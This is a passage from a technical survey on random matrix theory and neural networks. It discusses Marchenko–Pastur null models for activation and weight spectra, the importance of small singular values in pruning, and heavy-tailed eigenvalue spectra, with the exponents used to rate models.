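Random weights can also produce outliers, most simply through a nonzero mean. Benigni and Péché note that their centring condition leaves the bulk unchanged but avoids one very large eigenvalue. In an uncentred ReLU layer of width 4,096, the mean direction accounts for about 32% of the sum of squares, about 1,900 times as much as the average direction. Centring each column removes this outlier. But if the inputs vary in length by 10%, all the ReLU outputs grow and shrink together, and the mean direction still has about 20 times the average variance after centring. Layer normalisation would prevent this in a transformer by giving the inputs nearly equal lengths.

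Structure in the inputs can also pass through random weights. If one input direction has ten times the variance of the others, perhaps because the texts fall into two groups, one random ReLU layer turns it into a population eigenvalue of about 8.4, far above a band that ends at 3.2. This outlier reflects a real difference between the texts, but the network did not learn it. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024) analyses such outliers, including how closely the sample eigenvectors align with the true ones.

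Attention also lowers the dimension of activations. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) cites a proof by Dong and colleagues that attention alone loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. This happens because attention averages vectors. In an untrained transformer, it spreads almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so each output is roughly the average of everything before it. If the vectors being averaged are independent, the outputs at positions 500 and 1,000 have a correlation of 0.71, because the vectors in the first average make up half of those in the second. Over a text of 1,024 tokens, the outputs of one such layer have a participation ratio of only about 4. Adding them back to the residual stream hides most of the effect. In a layer of width 4,096, the sum has a participation ratio of about 810, compared with 819 for the original vectors. The collapse is severe in the attention outputs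 themselves, or when attention layers follow one another without residual connections.

Independent entries and random weights are therefore different null models, and rejecting the first does not show whether training had any effect. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights can show this, provided that the inputs and sample size match. In small simulations, Fan and Wang found that training stretched the bulk and produced outliers that were highly predictive of the labels. The outliers' link to the labels supports Ettori's view of them, but the stretching shows that training changes the bulk too.

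### Measurements on trained networks

Wang and colleagues found effective ranks of about 60% of the width for attention outputs and 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs, but they don't compare these with a null spectrum. For 10 million independent vectors with a flat population spectrum, the effective rank would be above 99.9% of the width. Even if correlation between tokens reduced the sample to the equivalent of 100,000 independent vectors, the effective rank would still be about 99.5%.

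The residual stream therefore doesn't have a flat noise bulk either, although an effective rank of 90% sounds close to full rank. Effective rank is computed from the singular values. If these followed a log-normal distribution, an effective rank of 90% would mean that a typical eigenvalue differs from the median by a factor of about 2.5, and that the participation ratio is 43% of the width. At an effective rank of 60%, the typical factor would be about 7.5.

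The attention figure holds up better across models than the comparison with the residual stream does. These are effective ranks from middle layers on SlimPajama, a large English text collection, as percentages of the width:

| Model | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 58% | 39% |

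In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three sites. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version still gives the 60% figure for attention outputs but no longer gives the 90% figure for the other sites.

Jha and Reagen study the other main component, the feed-forward layer (MLP), which expands each vector to a larger hidden width, applies an activation function, and projects the result back. They compute the covariance from all the tokens in a batch, treating the tokens as independent. They call the result exact, which is true for that batch, but the batch is still a sample.

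Their main finding is that the participation ratio rises when the hidden units pass through the activation function. They describe this as the nonlinearity reinjecting variance into unused directions. But random weights also produce a rise. If the input to a layer with 3,072 hidden units has a participation ratio of 100, random weights give about 97 before a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and about 180 after it. It would be more useful to test whether training makes the rise larger than this.

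Their results for GPT-2 models with different hidden widths allow a partial comparison. The vectors entering the layer have 768 dimensions, so their participation ratio is at most 768. Putting this maximum into the rule for random weights, with pre-activations of mean zero and variance one, gives a ceiling for a random GELU layer:

| Hidden width | 768 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
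| Trained model, median over layers | 292 | 573 | 1,002 | 1,822 |
| Ceiling for random weights | 504 | 751 | 993 | 1,185 |

The trained value at width 6,144 is well above the ceiling. Sampling error would lower the measured value, so it can't explain this. Training must therefore have made these activations higher-dimensional than random weights of this kind could. This may be because most hidden units stay near zero for most tokens, which makes the layer less linear. At width 768, the trained value is below the ceiling, but uneven inputs or a small batch could cause that without any learning. These results come from models that normalise the input to each block. In models that normalise after each block, the trained value at width 6,144 was only 71.

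The feed-forward results depend on the choice of tokens. In the standard GPT-2 models, the participation ratio after the activation function was up to 125% higher for late tokens than for early ones. Using only part of the batch changed it by 16.7% with 5% of the tokens, 10.2% with 10%, 33.5% with 25% and 30.2% with half. Sampling bias alone would shrink steadily as the sample grew, so something else must contribute, such as a few unusual tokens or differences between training runs. Over the course of training, this participation ratio had a correlation of −0.94 with validation loss when computed on the full batch, but only −0.24 with half the tokens. Interpreting its level therefore requires repeated samples of tokens.

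*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a related result for logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. It builds a matrix of logits whose rows are prompts and whose columns are possible continuations paired with next tokens. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the singular values fall as a power law with exponent 0.536. Squaring them gives an exponent of about 1.07 for the variances, close to the value of 1 reported for mouse visual cortex. The exponent for a layer's activations could be different, because later layers transform them before they become logits. Unlike the activation studies, this study also compares stages of training. It found that the low-rank structure was absent at the start and emerged early in pretraining.

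| Study | Sample | Selection of tokens | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 million vectors per site | Mixed documents, cut at 1,024 tokens | None, but five repeated samples at one site |
| Jha and Reagen, GPT-2 | One batch | Every token | None |
| Jha and Reagen, image model | 3.2 million vectors | All 64 patches of every training image | None |
| Golowich and colleagues | Up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations | Random extracts from a text collection | Random matrices and early checkpoints |

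Wang and colleagues also excluded the rare activations whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean, so their spectra describe ordinary tokens.

### Estimating the population spectrum

If activations have no flat background, subtracting a noise level makes little sense, and it is better to estimate the whole population spectrum. The Marchenko–Pastur equation gives the sample spectrum from the population spectrum, so estimating the population spectrum means inverting that equation.

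Averages of powers show how the reversal works. Let $p_k$ be the average k-th power of the population eigenvalues and $m_k$ the corresponding average for the sample. For independent samples,

$$m_1 = p_1, \qquad m_2 = p_2+\gamma p_1^2, \qquad m_3 = p_3+3\gamma p_1p_2+\gamma^2p_1^3.$$

Suppose 16,384 vectors in 4,096 dimensions give $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 1.788$. Subtracting γ = 0.25 leaves $p_2 = 1.538$, so the true participation ratio is 4,096/1.538 = 2,663, which is the value for one random ReLU layer. The third equation then gives $p_3$, and so on.

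Kong and Valiant use this idea by estimating each $p_k$ without bias, multiplying dot products around closed loops of distinct samples, and then searching for a spectrum with those averages. For k = 2, the estimate uses pairs of distinct vectors, as does Chun and colleagues' corrected participation ratio. The method can work with fewer samples than dimensions, but the estimates for high powers are noisy and depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues.

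El Karoui represents the population spectrum as weights on a grid of possible eigenvalues and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying the Marchenko–Pastur equation at many complex values of z. Ledoit and Wolf instead start with a list of candidate population eigenvalues, calculate the sample eigenvalues they would produce, and adjust the list until these match the observed ones.

None of these methods can recover fine detail from a small sample. If half of the 4,096 population eigenvalues are 0.9 and half are 1.1, the sample spectrum is still a single continuous band until n exceeds about 408,000. Below that, many other population spectra, including smooth ones, would produce almost the same band, and small errors in the data can change which one fits best. All three methods also assume independent samples, so they would treat the extra spread from correlated tokens as real differences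 in variance.

### Counting components without a gap

Even a perfect estimate of the population spectrum may not give a number of components, because a spectrum that decays smoothly has no point separating components from noise. If the spectrum is instead flat except for ten strong spikes, the number is ten, and more data will confirm it.

Suppose the i-th population eigenvalue of a layer of width 4,096 is proportional to 1/i. For a direction with variance $t_i$ to produce a separate outlier, sampling must not blur it into its neighbours. The condition is approximately

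$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{t_j}{t_i-t_j}\right)^2 < 1.$$

For a flat background, this reduces to the threshold h > √γ. When $t_i$ is proportional to 1/i, each term in the sum is $i^2/(j-i)^2$, so the total is about $\pi^2i^2/3$. Direction i therefore stands out only if i is less than about $0.55\sqrt{n}$. The number of outliers keeps growing with the square root of the sample size until it approaches the width of the layer:

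| Rule | Components |
|---|---|
| Separate outliers with 1,024 samples | 17 |
| Separate outliers with 16,384 samples | 70 |
| Separate outliers with 1.6 million samples | 705 |
| Population participation ratio | 48 |
| 70% of the population variance | 284 |
| 90% of the population variance | 1,683 |
| Exact rank | 4,096 |

All of these counts are correct for the same layer. The first three depend on how much data the researcher collected, and the others depend on which definition they chose. A count from a spectrum like this can help with practical decisions, such as how many directions to keep for a given reconstruction error, but it isn't the number of features or mechanisms in the network.

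## What does the same comparison show for weight matrices?

Researchers also compare weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is a better justified null model for weights than for activations. Most weight matrices start as independent random numbers of equal variance, so the law describes their spectra before training. Researchers can also analyze the whole matrix without sampling texts, which avoids the problems of having few prompts and correlated tokens.

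If a weight matrix W has N entries along its longer side and m along its shorter side, and its entries have variance σ² at initialisation, the singular values of W/√N initially fill the band from σ(1 − √q) to σ(1 + √q), where q = m/N. BERT's MLP up-projection expands each vector from 768 to 3,072 coordinates, so q = 0.25 and the band runs from 0.5σ to 1.5σ. In a square matrix the band starts at zero, so no singular value can fall below the band.

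For weight matrices, the comparison is useful for locating where training changed the spectrum and measuring the size of the change. With activations, we use it to test whether an outlier would reappear in a fresh sample. Weights have no fresh sample, and we already know that training changed the matrix, so a p-value adds nothing.

Agreement with the law is harder to interpret. Multiplying W by a rotation changes what the layer computes but leaves every singular value the same. Weak learned components can also go unnoticed, because the detection threshold for spikes applies to weights too. In a square matrix with σ = 1, the band ends at 2, and a learned component needs a singular value above 1 to produce an outlier.

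A histogram of the individual weights is even less sensitive. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* observes that the weights of trained GPT-2 models still look nearly Gaussian, and suggests they may not have moved far from their starting values. But if a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 1 gains a learned component with a singular value of 10, five times the edge of the band, the variance of its entries rises by only about 2.4%, too little to notice in a histogram.

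### What training does to the band

Most training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This directly lowers the σ of the random part of a matrix without changing the shape of the spectrum. A band computed from the original σ would be too wide, so researchers usually refit σ to the trained matrix.

The simplest estimate of σ² is the variance of all the entries, but this includes the learned components. If a few large outliers account for 20% of the sum of squares in BERT's up-projection, the estimate of σ is 12% too high, and the fitted band runs from about 0.56 to 1.68 times the true σ instead of 0.5 to 1.5. Outliers just above the true upper edge then fall inside the band and are missed. About 25 of the 768 singular values fall below the band's lower edge and look learned, although they come from random weights. Fitting σ to the middle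 of the spectrum, as Ke and colleagues' bulk eigenvalue matching does, largely avoids both errors.

Weight decay shrinks the noise in weight matrices, but when a network multiplies two of them together, as attention heads do with their query and key matrices, it also pushes the product towards low rank. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, by Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, studies this case. A component of the product with singular value s can come from factors of size a and b with ab = s, and the penalty (a² + b²)/2 is smallest when a and b both equal √s. The minimum penalty is then s, or the sum of the singular values when there are several. Penalising this sum pushes small singular values to zero, so a low-rank product may partly reflect weight decay.

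The spectrum also depends on how the researcher writes down the network. Normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which the researcher can absorb into the next weight matrix without changing any output. If half of the squared gains are 0.5 and half are 1.5, absorbing them raises the upper edge for independent weights with q = 0.25 from 1.5σ to about 1.68σ. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if the researcher treats the gains the same way in each.

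### Image classifiers with wrong labels

Earlier work made this comparison on image classifiers. In 2022, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow examined the bulk with finer tests than a histogram. One test looked at the gaps between neighbouring singular values, and another checked whether the entries of each singular vector follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m for a vector with m entries. The bulk matched random-matrix predictions on both tests, and only some large singular values and their vectors deviated. A later abstract, *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, concludes that major parts of the weights remain random after training.

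However, a matrix can have structure and still pass both tests. Many structured matrices have the same gap statistics as pure noise, and the entries of a learned direction can look Gaussian if it involves all neurons about equally.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, tested whether the random-looking part matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with some labels shuffled so that the networks had to memorise errors. In the first hidden layer of a network trained with correct labels, 14.3% of the singular vectors failed the Porter–Thomas test. These had singular values above 2.3, close to the fitted band edge of about 2.

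Deleting small singular values had little effect on networks trained on correct labels. In one convolutional layer, training accuracy stayed high until about 90% of the values were gone. When all the labels were random, accuracy dropped sharply after 30%. The memorised labels therefore depended on intermediate singular values whose vectors had passed the randomness test, which is direct evidence that such vectors can carry information the network uses.

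Since those intermediate values mostly stored errors, removing them could improve accuracy on new images. Staats and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose how many to delete. They also corrected the remaining outliers, which the noise had pushed upward. The standard correction is equivalent to the one for inflated eigenvalues in the spiked model. For a square matrix with σ = 1, it moves an outlier at 2.5 back to 2.

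Deletion alone improved test accuracy by up to 2.5% with 40% wrong labels, and the combined method improved it by up to 6% across the noise levels tested. It didn't help networks that had trained for much longer than they needed to memorise the data, which Staats and colleagues attribute to information and noise mixing in the spectrum. It also didn't improve test performance for VGG19, a large network trained on ImageNet.

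This result encouraged researchers to use the Marchenko–Pastur edge for pruning. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) sets the singular values below the edge to zero. One of its numerical checks adds five components with singular values from 30 to 70 to a square noise matrix whose singular-value band ends at 2. Components this strong are easy to separate, so the check is a weak test of how the method handles those near the threshold. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) combines the Marchenko–Pastur law with regularisation.

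The Marchenko–Pastur law fits some layers much better than others. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) gives two examples from ViT-B/16, an image transformer. In one layer, 99.73% of the spectrum lies in the fitted bulk and the fitting error is 0.01, while in the other, the bulk holds 73% and the error is 0.74.

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix*, compared two ways of fitting σ: bulk eigenvalue matching and Gaussian broadening, which fits the law to a smoothed spectrum. They chose three networks for which an earlier test had rejected heavy-tailed spectra, and trained them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. Each pair below gives the number of outliers from eigenvalue matching and from Gaussian broadening:

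| Fully connected layer | Singular values | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer perceptron, first layer | 1,024 | 51 / 47 | 226 / 260 |
| LeNet, first layer | 500 | 53 / 53 | 138 / 117 |
| AlexNet, second layer | 4,096 | 11 / 11 | 10 / 10 |

In the first two networks, the training data affected the counts much more than the fitting method did. The law also fitted less well for CIFAR-10, which makes the higher counts less certain. Nishikawa and colleagues checked the effect on accuracy in one case, and LeNet scored 76.3% on CIFAR-10 after pruning with either method. AlexNet's counts are close to ten, the number of classes in both data sets, though this may be a coincidence.

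### Transformers depart at both ends

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the comparison to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, departed strongly from the law in all three models. Attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, which show how the outliers developed. In block 20, the value matrix had strong outliers by the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, while the attention-output matrix changed mainly through regularisation. Block 2, near the input, had fewer and smaller outliers.

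To find out whether the departures are related to the data, Staats and colleagues compared two sets of directions. The right singular vectors $v_k$ of a weight matrix are the input directions that it stretches by its singular values. The eigenvectors $f_j$ of the activation covariance are the principal directions of the vectors that enter the same layer. For each $v_k$, they computed its largest overlap with any eigenvector:

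$$O_k=\max_j\,(v_k\cdot f_j).$$

In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the overlap was above 0.5 for singular vectors outside the band and much lower for those inside it. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.12, so 0.5 is far above chance. Llama's query matrix also showed significant overlap for its few large outliers. In its 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap expected by chance is about 0.06.

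Surprisingly, BERT's up-projection also had singular values below the band, and their vectors overlapped with the activation eigenvectors too. The same happened in Pythia's up- and down-projections, and in Llama's key, value, gate and up-projection matrices. None of these matrices is square, so their bands have a lower edge above zero. Staats and colleagues set σ² from the variance of all the entries because some of Llama's matrices were strongly regularised. This choice can create false outliers at the lower end, but not the overlap, which doesn't depend on σ.

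In Pythia, the singular directions of the weight matrices did not overlap with the activations at initialisation. After 1,000 training steps, the largest singular directions of every matrix in block 10 did, but the smallest directions of the down-projection overlapped only late in training. The attention-output matrix gained some overlap early and then lost it. The pattern was different in block 15, where the attention-output matrix overlapped with the activations at its largest singular values and the down-projection did not overlap at its smallest.

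Some overlap follows from how networks learn. In plain gradient descent, each update to W is a sum of outer products of error signals and input vectors, so the rows of the total change are combinations of the layer's inputs. The overlap measure also ignores how much the activations vary along the matching eigenvector. An overlap of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the squared length of $v_k$ lies along that eigenvector, and the activations could vary very little in that direction.

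### Deleting the small singular values

Staats and colleagues also tested whether the small singular values matter to the model's predictions. They sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia by size and split them into ten equal groups. They then deleted one group from every matrix of a given type and recorded the increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Deleting the largest tenth increased perplexity greatly for every type of matrix. For query, key and value matrices, the increase was smaller when the deleted singular values were smaller. But for up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than deleting intermediate groups.

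This contradicts the common habit of compressing a matrix by discarding its smallest singular values. That method gives the best low-rank approximation to W itself, and in random weights with q = 0.25 the smallest tenth of the singular values holds only about 3% of the sum of squares. But what matters to the network is the change in the layer's output. If $\tilde W$ is the matrix after deletion, the average squared change is

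$$\mathbb{E}\,|(W-\tilde W)x|^2=\sum_{k\ \text{deleted}}\nu_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_k^\top x)^2\big],$$

where $\nu_k$ is the k-th singular value of W. Deleting a singular value of 0.5 along a direction where the inputs have a mean square of 100 changes the output by 25. Deleting a value of 1.5 where the mean square is 1 changes it by only 2.25. Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, note that compression methods which weight the error by the input activations do significantly better than unweighted ones.

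Directions with small singular values can also have a specific function. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) studies the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to token scores. It finds that signals along the directions with the smallest singular values are responsible for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

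Staats and colleagues then varied the timing of the deletion. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and deleted groups of singular values from all its matrices except the embeddings. Accuracy stayed within the variation between five runs when they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they deleted it afterwards. According to the abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

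They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. But fine-tuning after a deletion also lets the network repair the damage, which could explain the difference even if small values have no special role. Pythia's small values also mattered without task-specific fine-tuning. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a student project on a compressed version of BERT, reports that small values matter most early in fine-tuning and less with longer training. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning an aligned model could remove its alignment. This is possible, but an experiment on yes-or-no questions doesn't test it.

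Weights that training never changed can also matter. In the same paper, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then deleted small singular values from these two layers until they had removed 80% of the sum of the singular values. The normal network still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance. Training had not changed the frozen layers, but the later layers had adapted to their specific outputs. So a network can depend on a matrix even when the matrix's spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law perfectly.

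### Full-rank weights and low-rank activations

Staats and colleagues cite a study by Yu and Wu which found that the activations of transformers are often low-rank while their weight matrices are not. These findings are compatible. For example, the following weight matrix has full rank, but if every input lies along the first coordinate, every output lies on one line:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}t\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}t\\3t\end{pmatrix}.$$

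The second column never affects the output, so gradient descent doesn't update it, and it keeps its random initial values apart from any weight decay. A large layer whose inputs occupy few dimensions can keep a random-looking bulk for the same reason.

Random weights also make the variance of activations less even across directions. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the outputs have the same spectrum as the weight matrix. For a square random matrix, the effective rank by Wang and colleagues' measure is then about 80% of the width, compared with about 62% for the attention output in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Staats and colleagues found that the attention-output matrices of the same model are close to random, so part of the low effective rank may have existed before training.

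An outlier among a weight matrix's singular values doesn't establish a dominant direction in the activations. Suppose a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1, but the inputs have variances of 0.01 and 1 along them. The outputs then have a variance of 1 along both, so the outlier doesn't appear in the output spectrum. To support a claim about an activation subspace, the researcher has to run the network on relevant texts and measure how much its activations vary along the proposed directions. Even a perfect account of one matrix would not explain the residual stream, because the stream is the sum of the outputs of many layers.

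## Where do heavy-tailed spectra come from, and do they break the test?

Many trained weight matrices have a heavy-tailed spectrum, meaning that the number of eigenvalues falls off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no visible upper edge. Researchers also call a matrix heavy-tailed when its individual entries follow a power law, so that a few entries are far larger than the rest.

If the matrix entries are not heavy-tailed, a heavy-tailed spectrum means that they are not independent noise of equal variance, and the Marchenko–Pastur test correctly rejects that null model. If the entries are heavy-tailed, even independent noise produces outlying eigenvalues, so an outlier no longer implies a shared direction.

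### Ordinary entries with heavy-tailed eigenvalues

To build a heavy-tailed spectrum from ordinary entries, fill a matrix Z with independent Gaussian numbers, multiply its j-th column by $\sqrt{t_j}$, where the $t_j$ follow a power law, and apply a random rotation Q:

$$W = Z\,\operatorname{diag}(\sqrt{t_1},\dots,\sqrt{t_d})\,Q.$$

Each entry of W is a weighted sum of many independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too. As long as no single $t_j$ dominates, the entries have about the same variance, and their histogram looks like ordinary noise. But the rotation leaves the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ unchanged, so the spectrum keeps the heavy tail from the $t_j$.

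Shuffling all the entries of a matrix shows where the heavy tail of its spectrum comes from, because shuffling keeps every number but breaks the correlations. The tail came from correlations if the spectrum collapses to the Marchenko–Pastur band, and from the entries themselves if the tail survives. In trained weights, the tails seem to come from correlations. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, cite measurements of modern networks in which the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed but the entries are not.

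### Phases of training

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a weight matrix as a random part plus a learned part, and sort spectra into five phases and one degenerate case:

| Phase | Spectrum | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits all of it | Too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | Extra eigenvalues at or just above the edge | Moderate |
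| Bulk plus spikes | A clear bulk and a few much larger eigenvalues | Strong, with low rank |
| Bulk decay | The bulk fits poorly and trails off into a tail | Too complex for a few spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge | Dominant, with correlations at every scale |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Over-regularised |

They moved a small image classifier from the random-like phase to the heavy-tailed one by reducing the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2. Accuracy on new images also rose. They use the term heavy-tailed self-regularisation for the idea that training itself restrains the network, to a degree that can be measured from the spectrum.

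Their main measure is the exponent α in a fitted eigenvalue density proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The exponent for mouse visual cortex instead describes how the i-th eigenvalue depends on i. If the density has exponent α, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$, so α = 2 corresponds to 1/i.

Martin and Mahoney fitted power laws to the eigenvalues of three layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and got exponents (α) of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Across all the image and language models they examined, more than 80% of layers had an α between 2 and 4. In the image models, a power law, sometimes with an exponential cutoff, always fitted better than an exponential or log-normal curve. But the eigenvalues of AlexNet's first fully connected layer reach only about 30, and this narrow range makes it hard to distinguish a power law from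 other slowly falling curves.

### Power-law data and gradient noise

The heavy tail may come from the data. Images and text often have power-law covariances, and these could carry over to a network's weights. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that if the data were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data should have the same tail exponent, and they don't.

Another explanation is random variation in the gradient, which arises because each training step uses only part of the data. Suppose each step multiplies a weight's distance x from its optimum by a random factor a and adds a small random amount b:

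$$x_{t+1} = a_t x_t + b_t.$$

If a is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, x tends to shrink, because one step with each value multiplies it by 0.75. But a run of steps with a = 1.5 occasionally makes x very large. In the long run, the probability that |x| exceeds u falls as $u^{-s}$, where the tail index s is the positive number for which the average of $a^s$ is 1. Here s = 1, which is a very heavy tail.

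The evidence about gradient noise is mixed. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured heavy-tailed noise in nanoGPT, a small language model, and found that its size rose in proportion to the gradient. Near an optimum, the gradient grows with distance from it, so such noise would act much like the random factor a. But *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found no heavy-tailed noise in its image classifiers at random initialisation, and had to add some for its experiments. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues) describes evidence on both sides and a lack of formal statistical tests.

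The larger problem is that this mechanism produces heavy-tailed weights, while trained networks have heavy-tailed eigenvalues but weights that are not heavy-tailed. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), which develops the mechanism, leaves the step from weights to spectra for future work.

### Large steps without noise

In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) produced heavy-tailed spectra without power-law inputs or gradient noise. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 vectors of independent Gaussian noise, whose labels depended on a single direction. Every training step used the whole data set.

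The first update is close to rank one, because there is only one direction to learn. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, rescales the entries of the update to roughly the learning rate η, however small the gradient is. The update therefore has a singular value of about $\eta\sqrt{1{,}500\times1{,}000}$, or 1,225 when η = 1, while the largest singular value of the random initial weights is about 70. This creates a spike in the spectrum, which further steps spread into a tail. The tail appeared after 10 steps with a learning rate of 1, but took up to 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

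Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, timed this transition in 330 runs of a similar model. According to the fitted formula, doubling the gap between spike and bulk after the first step shortens the time to the transition by about 35%, and doubling the input dimension lengthens it by about 71%. The formula explains 68% of the variation among runs that developed a tail. Liu also proves that Adam doesn't always spread a spike, because its updates stay at rank one if every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix.

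The results for plain gradient descent conflict. Kothapalli and colleagues show a heavy tail after 10 steps with a learning rate of 2,000, but none of Liu's gradient-descent runs met Liu's criterion for one. That criterion combines four measurements, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a heavy tail. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) derives only a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with spikes for a related model trained by stochastic gradient descent.

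These experiments show that power-law data and gradient noise aren't necessary for a heavy-tailed spectrum. Large networks may acquire theirs differently, since they learn far more than one direction.

### Weaker repulsion between eigenvalues

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a family of random matrices that includes both kinds of spectrum. Their model weakens the usual repulsion between eigenvalues by replacing the product of pairwise differences in their joint density with

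$$\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|^{\kappa/N},$$

where N is the number of eigenvalues. A large κ gives the Marchenko–Pastur law, and a small κ gives a heavy tail. They argue that structure in a matrix lowers κ by making its eigenvectors less random. In a diagonal matrix with independent entries, for example, the eigenvalues are just those entries, so they don't repel one another at all and κ is zero. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, κ is 1,000 without structure. It is only about 10 if the eigenvectors combine one pattern across 100 blocks with another inside blocks of size 10.

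The model fits all the phases in a small image classifier when κ is set to infinity for the early phases and to values from 5.5 down to 0.001 for the later ones. But κ is an extra parameter, so the model was likely to fit better than the Marchenko–Pastur law.

The model also seems to conflict with evidence from trained weights. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow found that the gaps between neighbouring singular values match those of ordinary random matrices. But with thousands of eigenvalues, κ/N is almost zero, so neighbouring eigenvalues in this model hardly repel. The model may still describe the overall shape of the spectrum, but a fitted κ doesn't measure the repulsion between the weights' singular values.

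### Does the exponent predict quality?

If a heavier tail reflects better training, researchers can use α to rate a network without test data. Hodgkinson and colleagues call power-law exponents unusually strong indicators of model quality, and other researchers use them to set learning rates and pruning levels for individual layers. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) compared three training outcomes in small networks: an unchanged spectrum, a bulk with one spike, and a heavy tail. The heavy-tailed networks generalised best, and their leading directions aligned with those that determined the labels.

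This is a correlation, and training choices can affect both the spectrum and the accuracy. In Martin and Mahoney's experiment, reducing the batch size changed both together, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other. Kothapalli and colleagues say it is unclear whether heavy tails are necessary for generalisation. They found strong generalisation with exponents between 2 and 2.5, while in Liu's runs the heaviest tails did not consistently give the lowest test error.

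The exponent α is also a poor measure of training quality across architectures. ResNet-152 is a more accurate classifier than AlexNet, but in Martin and Mahoney's own results its final layer has a higher α (3.52 versus 3.02), which should indicate worse training.

### Matrix shape changes the exponent

A common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest eigenvalues:

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

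It returns a number whether or not the eigenvalues follow a power law. Applying it to the upper half of the Marchenko–Pastur law gives these values for pure noise:

| Shape of noise matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 × 4,096 | 512 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated α | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

All three values fall between 2 and 4, the range typical of trained layers, and the square matrix looks the best trained. Martin and Mahoney used a different fitting method, so these values don't apply directly to their results. But a Hill exponent means little without the exponent of an untrained matrix of the same shape for comparison.

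Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, identified this problem and proposed a fix called FARMS. It cuts each weight matrix into overlapping submatrices with a fixed ratio of rows to columns, usually one, and estimates the exponent α from their pooled eigenvalues. In untrained image classifiers, the usual method gave much higher exponents for some layers than for others, while FARMS gave nearly the same exponent for every layer.

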